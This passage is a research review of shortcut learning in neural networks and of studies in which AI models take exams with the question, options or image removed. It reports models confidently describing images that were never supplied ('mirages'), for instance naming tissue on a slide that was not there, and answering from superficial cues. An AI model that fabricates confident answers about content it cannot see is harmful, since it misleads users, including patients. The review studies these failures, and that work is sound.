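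- Optimisation, the procedure that changes the weights. Large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

The 2018 papers conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. On its own, this claim is nearly circular, because the main evidence that a solution was easy is that a network learned it. An explanation needs a measure of ease that doesn't depend on what the network learned.

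### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proposed one measure of a feature's simplicity. They count the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two categories as well as possible using that feature alone. If high values always mean "A" and low values "B", one piece is enough. If the As and Bs alternate in five bands, it takes four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that need few pieces.

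The artificial examples had 50 features, each of which predicted the category perfectly. A single cut separated the categories on one feature, while the other 49 had five bands each. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the category. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and shuffling all 49 others made no difference. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex features.

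Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it could be right only 95% of the time, and used seven-band features that were still right every time. The networks ignored the perfect features and scored about 95% on new examples. This failure is stranger than the grass rule because it lowers accuracy even when the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Trying many combinations of step size, batch size and other settings did not fix it. Accuracy on the training examples was above 98%, so the networks had evidently memorised some of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that would have explained them.

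Something similar happened when each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Few features in real photographs come in alternating bands, and it is only a hypothesis that shortcuts such as grass are simple in this sense. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. They rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer (one layer of units between the input and the output).

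### How one feature starves another

Gradient starvation is an account of how the features favored by simplicity bias win out over others. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where their analysis assumed that each category contained a single example. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a more general version for networks that learn with cross-entropy.

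Suppose a network gives each photograph a score, positive for "cow" and negative for "not a cow". The margin, *m*, is the score itself if the photograph shows a cow, and minus the score if it doesn't. A positive margin therefore means a correct answer, and a large one means a confident correct answer. The cross-entropy loss for the photograph is

loss = log(1 + e^(−*m*))

A small increase in the margin lowers this loss at a rate of 1 ÷ (1 + e^*m*), which is also the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. We call this rate the photograph's pull because it scales the photograph's entire contribution to the next change in the weights.

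| Margin | Pull |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

If grass predicts cows perfectly and is easier to learn than their outline, training goes roughly as follows:

1. At the start, margins are near 0 and every photograph has a pull of about 0.5. Each one contributes to learning both grass and outline.
2. The weights that detect grass improve faster, and the margins rise.
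3. Once the margins reach 4, each photograph's pull is 0.018, or one twenty-eighth of what it was.
4. The outline is still visible and still predicts the answer, but what the photographs contribute to learning it has shrunk by the same factor. Learning it slows almost to a halt.

The loss depends only on the margin, not on which feature produced it.

If the network relies on grass, an exception such as a cow on a beach may have a margin of −4 and a pull of 0.982, about 55 times that of a cow on grass. When 5% of the photographs are exceptions, their total pull is greater than that of the other 95%. Training then pushes the network to classify the exceptions correctly. It could do this by learning outlines or by memorising the exceptions, as Shah's networks seem to have done.

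Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated starvation with two groups of points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the groups, and a network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then moved the groups very slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

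Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that starvation occurs in a simplified setting with two categories and two features that interact during learning. When the stronger feature is made even stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. They acknowledge that starvation isn't always harmful. If the strongest feature keeps working on new data, ignoring the weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting.

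### Predictivity and availability

In Pezeshki's theory, a feature's "strength" depends on both how well it predicts the answer and how easily the network can pick it up. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these into predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it.

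They built artificial datasets in which they could vary each property on its own. Every example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature and a core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +*μ* when the label is +1 and on −*μ* when it is −1. The best rule that uses one feature answers according to whether the number is positive or negative, and the accuracy of this rule is the feature's predictivity, *ρ*. To get a chosen predictivity, they set

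*μ* = √2 · erf⁻¹(2*ρ* − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for areas under a bell curve. A predictivity of 0.90 gives a *μ* of about 1.28, and 0.85 gives about 1.04. The two classes' centres are 2*μ* apart, so these correspond to distances of about 2.56 and 2.07.

Hermann and colleagues made the network's input from the two numbers by multiplying each by an amplification factor, spreading it over 100 inputs in a random direction, and adding the results together. Amplifying a feature makes it more available but not more predictive, because it stretches the distance between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor. In some experiments they also reduced a feature's availability by passing it through layers of a random network, whose effect a learner would have to undo.

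Relying on the shortcut feature isn't always a mistake, since two imperfect features together usually predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an optimal classifier. They gave both a grid of 900 test points covering all combinations of the two features and measured

reliance = 2 × (share of answers matching the shortcut feature − share matching the core feature)

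The formula takes this form when both shares are at least half. A classifier that uses only the shortcut feature has a reliance of 1, because it matches that feature on every point and the core feature on half of them. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

A network can have a positive bias and still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, and the within-class correlation of 0.6 that Hermann and colleagues set between them, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. Its reliance is about −0.67, so a network's bias must exceed about 0.67 before its answers follow the shortcut more than the core feature.

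The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.90. When the shortcut feature was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. A less predictive shortcut could still outweigh the core feature if it was amplified enough. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, had almost none, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it.

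In pictures, enlarging a feature can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image, with colours that depended on the shortcut and core features. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, a standard convolutional network relied too much on the circle, even though it was less predictive than the square. This may help explain why backgrounds make effective shortcuts, since they usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

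They tested this idea on the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. The type of bird indicated the label 99% of the time, yet the networks' accuracy depended far more on the background than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed. These changes did not affect how well the background predicted the label, so availability must have mattered.

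### What the theory proves

Hermann and colleagues also gave a mathematical account of why nonlinear networks have this bias. Their nonlinear network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. When such a network is extremely wide, training it is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The network's design determines the similarity measure.

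They asked how much the learned predictions would change if one feature were scaled up slightly. In their approximation, a linear network can learn only one pattern. Scaling a feature changes the pattern's strength but not its form, so the network is equally sensitive to both features. A ReLU network can learn two patterns, and scaling a feature shifts the balance between them. This network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and *μ*. If the shortcut feature had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the network would be more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification was more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

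That figure is only illustrative, because the proof relies on simplifications. It replaces the ReLU network's measure of similarity with a quadratic approximation. It also assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together, which would make both features almost perfectly predictive, whereas the formula linking *μ* to predictivity assumes a standard deviation of 1. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, a measure of very fine changes, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a practical estimate of its size. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", but the proof supports that claim less strongly than their experiments support the existence of the bias.

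### Is cross-entropy to blame?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found severe shortcut learning in a linear model, which seems to contradict Hermann's result. Each of their examples had 300 inputs. One was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, with its value multiplied by 10. Another was the label itself, so a model that used only that input would never be wrong. The other 298 were random noise.

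After training on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the model classified every training example correctly. It scored under 40% on a test in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% accurate on the rest.

This happens because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, although by smaller and smaller amounts. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, long training moves its weights toward the max-margin solution, which is the rule with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin with the perfect feature alone takes a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the 90% of examples it fits. The model can memorise the exceptions by putting small weights on many of the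 noise inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut is large enough, this combination needs smaller weights than any rule that relies more on the perfect feature.

The two results probably differ because of the loss. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks with squared error, the squared difference between the score and the label. A margin of 5 is then as bad as −3, and the loss is zero only if every margin is exactly 1. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than inputs, the only linear rule that gives all examples the same margin uses the perfect feature alone. A linear model that reached zero squared error on their task would therefore have avoided the shortcut.

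But cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because Hermann's nonlinear networks also had a shortcut bias when trained with squared error. Shah and colleagues proved their result on simplicity bias for the hinge loss. With that loss, an example's gradient is exactly zero once its margin reaches a fixed value, so gradient starvation could be even more abrupt than with cross-entropy.

### Does it matter how many examples go into each step?

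Researchers also disagree about how optimisation affects shortcut learning. Full-batch training uses all the examples to calculate each change in the weights, while mini-batch training uses a small random group each time, which makes the steps noisier. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* argues that this noise helps networks learn the intended feature.

The paper's analysis models training as a game in which the training examples are the players. Each example pushes the weights either towards a part of the network that detects the core feature or towards a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. An example gains most when the others push in the same direction, so the game has two stable outcomes, in which all the examples push towards the core feature or all push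 towards the shortcut. Networks tend to learn the shortcut first, which gives it an early advantage. In full-batch training, the other examples outweigh the few that push towards the core feature, but in a small batch, a few of these can be enough to set the direction. The analysis proves that, under certain conditions, full-batch training ends with the shortcut and mini-batch training with the core feature.

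The experiments used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. The networks learned colour quickly and the digits' shapes later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it. However, the networks were tested on data from the same distribution as the training data, and the reported accuracies were close, at 98.06% for mini-batches and 97.10% for full batches. The theory also assumes that the network already has two parts that hardly interfere with each other.

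Shah's networks also trained on mini-batches but never learned the complex features. This may not be a direct contradiction, because the game begins only after the network can detect both features. Small batches might help a network rely more on a feature it has partly learned without helping it discover one it has missed.

Other researchers doubt that the bias comes from the optimiser. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, describe work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that networks favour simple functions even before training, when their weights are random. They also describe an experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in which full-batch training, with some added constraints, matched ordinary mini-batch training at 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks with equal accuracy may still use different features, so the second result provides little evidence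 about shortcuts.

These accounts are compatible. A network's design may make some features more available, the loss may then stop rewarding the others, and the batch size may affect whether the network recovers. The disagreement matters most for choosing a remedy, because changing the loss will not help much if the bias comes mainly from the design.

### What might prevent shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to remove the shortcut from the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues used a version of the coloured digits in which colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Random errors in the labels limited any rule based on shape to a score of 75%. A network trained normally scored 23.7% on the test images, and one trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%. Removing the colour works well, but someone has to know that colour is the problem.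 Changing the data can also create a new shortcut, as apparently happened with BERT and passive sentences.

Developers can instead keep the shortcut in the data and give more weight to the examples that break it. If the 50 cows away from grass together counted as much as the 950 on grass, and likewise for the other animals, the grass rule would be right only half the time. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on their birds, is a related method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Pezeshki and colleagues compared it with their own method on the task of telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so a model could use gender as a shortcut.

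| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.6% | 83.2% |

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which, unlike group DRO, does not need every training photograph to be labelled with its group. It adds a penalty for large scores to the loss, which keeps margins moderate so that the examples still have some influence on training. On the coloured digits it scored 68.4%, nearly as high as a network trained in greyscale. The network still learned the colours, and on blank coloured images it did as badly as an ordinary one. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour.

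A more drastic change is to use a generative classifier, which learns what the images in each category look like, then picks the category under which a new image is most probable. Geirhos and colleagues argue that learning to generate data forces a network to model all the variation in the data, so it could not ignore a cow's outline just because grass was enough to identify the cow. They caution that this alone does not guarantee that the network will perform well when conditions change. A model that learns what cow photographs look like also learns that they contain grass, so it may treat a cow on a beach as an improbable cow photograph.

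The most interesting remedies are those that don't require knowing what the shortcut is, because people can't label a cue they haven't noticed. However, choosing the settings for these remedies often does require knowing the shortcut. In the experiment with coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all the methods on the test condition itself, which they warn would not normally be possible. Their method had four settings to tune for the celebrity photographs.

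Puli and colleagues designed several losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, which encourages equal margins. They tested these losses without shortcut labels in the training or tuning data. The losses beat ordinary training in every such test, and also beat two-stage training methods that need more computation. They suit tasks in which some feature always gives the right answer, such as naming a plainly visible hair colour, but a doctor reading an X-ray for pneumonia may have no such feature.

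Even this is only partial evidence about unidentified shortcuts. The training procedure did not use information about which feature was the shortcut, but the experimenters knew and designed their tests around it. A network that stops using gender to guess hair colour could still be using something else that the test doesn't vary. Removing one shortcut does sometimes improve performance in other conditions. For example, the network trained on repainted photographs also performed better under most kinds of noise.

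*Deciphering Shortcut Learning* describes another problem with methods that try to make a network detect its own shortcuts. The network has to learn a shortcut fairly well before it can flag it, and by then the shortcut may be too well established to undo.

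## AI models answering exam questions with the question or image removed, 2024 to 2026

The networks in most of these experiments learned one task from one set of labelled examples. Large language models learn from general text, and developers often test them with multiple-choice exams like the ones students take. Researchers can therefore give a model exam questions with part of the material removed, as Katz and colleagues did with SAT candidates.

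### Four options and no question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four openly available language models only the answer options to multiple-choice questions, after a few worked examples in the same form. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always picking the most common answer. LLaMA-2 70B had the biggest gain, 33 percentage points on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. HellaSwag may be a special case, because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style could give the answer away.

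The models might have memorised the exams. To test this, Balepur and colleagues gave them questions in which the correct answer was repeated as all four options, or in which the options were blank, so a model could beat guessing only by remembering the correct letter. The models almost never beat guessing. But this test would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of a correct answer without its letter, and such a model could still recognise that wording among the original options.

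The models also judged each option on its own as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, they did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options. Such a comparison can reveal the missing question. LLaMA-2 did about as well when it had to guess the question before answering as when it answered directly. In 43 ARC cases, it chose the right answer after guessing the question, and its invented question fitted one of the options. In 42% of those cases, the invented question meant the same as the real one.

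Prompting a model this way shows which patterns it happens to use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model could learn to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to do this, then tested it on other questions from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score from the options alone |
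|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMMU-Pro contains questions about images from 30 academic subjects, and its makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. A specially trained model still got 51% right with neither the image nor the question. These scores are better evidence about the benchmarks than about how ordinary models behave. Before that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone.

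MMLU-Pro raised the number of options per question from MMLU's four to ten, using extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. That made blind guessing less useful but seems to have made the options more revealing. The options alone were enough to get 19% of the way from chance to a perfect score on MMLU, and 34% of the way on MMLU-Pro. Attempts to clean up a benchmark can also fail. Models that are merely prompted with the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better on GoldenSwag than its 87% on HellaSwag.

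### Exams for judges and doctors

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested a method for removing questions that a model can answer from the options alone. It used 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for candidates to its appeal courts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, saw only the options, in eight random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while random guessing would probably not do so for even one. Ovcharov discarded every question that Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku's score fell to 20.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% from the options alone. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample with the questions included, so it kept about 37% of its advantage over chance (25%) when they were removed.

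A model can score above 25% even when the options give nothing away. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered set, but only because it answered A 92% of the time and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's preference for certain letters would produce. After this correction, four of the 18 models kept an advantage of 8 to 27 points, and the other 14 kept at most 3 points.

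The textbook clues do not explain the four. Picking the longest option would have scored 27.8% on the full exam, and picking the one with the most words 30.1%. One question is about what a child under 14 may do without an adult. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", the phrase in Ukraine's civil code, and one wrong option has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knows the code could recognise the right phrase without seeing the question, so GPT-5.6 may have answered partly from knowledge of the law. Ovcharov did not test lawyers with the questions hidden, so nobody knows how well they would do.

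GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models that had done best in Ovcharov's first round, scored 22.8% on a set of Swiss university law exams with the questions removed, slightly below chance. Every option in that set is something like "i and iii", referring to statements in the question, so the options contain no legal content for a model to recognise.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the answer options rather than the question or image. They tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, first with the options and then without, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Guessing explains part of the drop, since a model that could answer 50.9% of the questions without options and guessed randomly on the rest would score about 63% on four-option questions. The other 19 points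 may come from models selecting correct answers they could not generate, or eliminating wrong ones. Some of the drop may also come from questions that make little sense without their options, such as "which of these is false?"

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models the options and asked them to write the missing question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded for 26.8% of the questions and the weakest for 9.3%. In the ordinary exam, models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. They may have remembered those questions, or easy questions may also be easy to reconstruct. No model both reconstructed and correctly answered more than about a quarter of the exam's questions, so this kind of familiarity cannot explain most of the scores. Reconstruction is only a rough measure of familiarity, though, since a model can fail to reconstruct a question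 it has seen.

### How models choose an option

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* examined the strategies models use to answer without seeing the question. Its 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 subjects. The models saw either the whole question or only the options, and were told to use "any strategy necessary". They answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning (a reasoning trace).

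All 12 models beat chance when they saw only the answer options. GPT-5 did best on ARC with 55.7%, a retained share of at least 41%. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 comparisons when models saw the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they did not, and longer reasoning added little. Ovcharov found a similar pattern on the judges' exam. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% with the questions and from 34.3% to 38.8% without them, though the increase without them could be due to chance.

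The experimenters then sorted 180 traces from three of the models on ARC, some leading to right answers and some to wrong ones, and found five strategies.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | All living things need energy to survive, so that option must be right |
| Ruling out false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
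| Inferring the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Using a superficial cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Only the last of these bypasses everything the exam is meant to measure. On ARC, traces that used it had about half the odds of reaching the right answer, while on MMLU no strategy made a significant difference. Trying to infer the question did not in itself improve the odds either, but inferring it correctly was associated with success. The inferred question matched the real one in 83% of successes and 9% of failures on ARC, and in 77% of successes and 13% of failures on MMLU. The 83% and 77% are far higher than the quarter of questions that the best medical models reconstructed, partly because they count only successful answers for which the model had proposed a question.

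The models may have worked out the question and then answered it, or they may sometimes have chosen an option for another reason and then made up a question to suit it. Questions made up this way would also match the real ones more often when the chosen option was correct. The traces passed three checks for consistency with the models' choices, but these do not establish whether the question or the choice came first. The models may also have relied on memory, although none of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word.

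One question asks which of four items would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. The experimenters removed this superficial cue by replacing the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose the bottle.

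### Images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., March 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of questions about pictures or videos, then repeated the tests with the pictures and videos removed. The unchanged instructions still told the models to answer from an image. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

On a separate set of 200 questions with no image and, in most cases, no instructions beyond the question, models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

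The figure of 70% to 80% is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them, so it includes lucky guesses. Lucky guesses matter most on VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, which consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

Asadi and colleagues give the numbers needed to correct the ratio for guessing, covering three models and three benchmarks. On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them. The uncorrected ratio is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or 63%. The retained share, which subtracts the 25% expected by chance from both scores, is (47.9 − 25) ÷ (76.0 − 25), or 45%. The other two benchmarks, on medicine and microscopy, have five options, so chance is 20%.

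| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Plain ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
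| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%, which is still a lot for tests of vision. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so the strongest model here was also the one that depended most on seeing the picture. Its results do not fit a claim that Asadi and colleagues make about every model and benchmark they tested, that accuracy without images exceeded what the images added. On MicroVQA the images added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1%. (The counts may come from a separate run.)

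The researchers also trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from a benchmark called ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. However, the training and test questions came from the same source and had the same distribution. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the text of the questions. It does not show whether the model could help a patient, since the model would give the same answer whatever the X-ray showed.

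Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks in the table. Guessing would account for much of that even in a flawless benchmark. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one is right is 58% with four options and 49% with five. The cleaned test may also be unfairly hard for the compared models, because it keeps only questions where the models' guesses from the text alone are wrong. GPT-5.1, given the images, scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance.

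### Whether models ignore the images they do have

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it is there, just as RoBERTa used the premise in sentence pairs it could have labelled without it. Images raised scores by 17 to 40 points in the table above, but accuracy cannot show what a model relied on for questions it gets right with or without the image. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

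How much accuracy models keep without the image also depends on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on questions written to require the image. Without it, their accuracy fell to between roughly 1% and 9%. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without.

An image-free score may also understate how much the text gives away. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an image model, did consistently worse than Vicuna, the language model inside it, on ordinary text questions from MMLU and ARC. An image model without an image may therefore miss cues that a text model would find, as the leading models evidently did on ReXVQA.

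Researchers can learn more by changing the image than by removing it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks. All seven fell to nearly chance with no image, but they changed their answers surprisingly little when the experimenters blacked out the key object. Asked whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B said yes for 99% of the original pictures and 94% of those with the object blacked out. The black patch kept the object's shape, such as that of a baseball glove, which was still a clue. Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 84%. When the experimenters replaced the object with something unrelated, six models still said that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of the pictures. These models do use images, but they seem to rely heavily on the general scene, much as people may "see" a glove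 because someone is playing baseball.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated images that contradict expectation, such as a black banana or a cat towering over a city, and wrote 4,698 questions about them. The best model got about 60% right and people got 96%. Some of the questions concern numbers and positions, which models may also get wrong in ordinary pictures, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

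Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models while the image was present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model then said it could not tell. Simple classifiers using one part of the models' internal activity told the two apart 57% to 75% of the time on matched pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording and one in which it forms something like a false image. The labels are only a stand-in, because a model may also give the same answer twice when the image confirms what it expected.

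### Where the comparison with students holds

Students and models both exploit badly written options. A test-wise student might choose the one item that does not belong in a kitchen, and guides to writing exams advise teachers to keep the options alike for this reason. The comparison is weaker for a model trained on a benchmark's options, because it can combine thousands of faint patterns that no person would notice, and students do not study from marked answers without the questions. The text-only model that beat the radiologists was trained this way, so it is a poor example of a model using a student's test-taking tricks.

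The parallel between models and people is closest when the test-taker works out what is missing. Students who answered SAT questions without the passages often said they had reconstructed the theme, and models' reasoning traces describe reconstructing the question. In both cases, success takes some skill but depends on the test's format, so it is weak evidence for or against the student's reading ability or the model's knowledge of biology.

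Partial knowledge also helps people and models in much the same way. A pupil who knows what spiders eat can rule out an option, and so can a model. This is one reason to be careful in interpreting the 31-point fall in the medical exams. Doctors would presumably do worse without the options too, but Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test doctors that way, so the size of the fall cannot show that models depend on the options more than people do.

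Comparing models with students becomes misleading on the question of whether they know they are guessing. A student without the passage can see that it is missing. In the mirage experiments, the instructions implied that there was an image and demanded an answer. Most students in that position would point out that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was gone and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro. They infer that the model works differently when it assumes that there is an image. It may instead have become more cautious, since the new instruction also asked it to justify its guess. On the judges' exam, where the usual instructions already said that the question was hidden, calling the task a guessing task lowered GPT-5.6's score by only about five points.

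Models also often answer even when they can choose "I don't know." In *Test-Time Reasoners*, adding that option lowered accuracy by no more than five points. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, six of the seven models almost never chose "unknown" when there was no image. Two of those six could use the option, since they chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) attributes mirages to ordinary training, in which every question comes with its proper image and a correct answer. This explanation doesn't assume that the model wants something like marks, as a student who guesses usually does and as people imply when they say that a model cheats. Ignoring the image raises the loss only by the information that the image adds to the question, which is very little if the wording nearly settles the answer.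 And because no training example lacks an image, the model is never rewarded for pointing out that one is missing. Ahmed and colleagues added examples with blank or wrong images, for which the right response was to decline. On such images, the share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88%, depending on the model, to 3–18%. The models also became too ready to decline. Across four training runs, one model turned down 3.5% to 25% of valid images.

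Like students who study past papers, models may have seen exam questions before, but the scale is different because a model's training text may contain the very benchmark it is later tested on. Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, as knowing who set the paper might help a student. Ovcharov tested whether models remembered questions in more detail by hiding one wrong option and asking them to supply it word for word. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases, which is hard to explain unless it had seen some of the questions. But it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone, whereas a student who could recite the wrong answers from an old paper would almost certainly know the right ones. Memory therefore does not seem to have produced the high scores on this exam.

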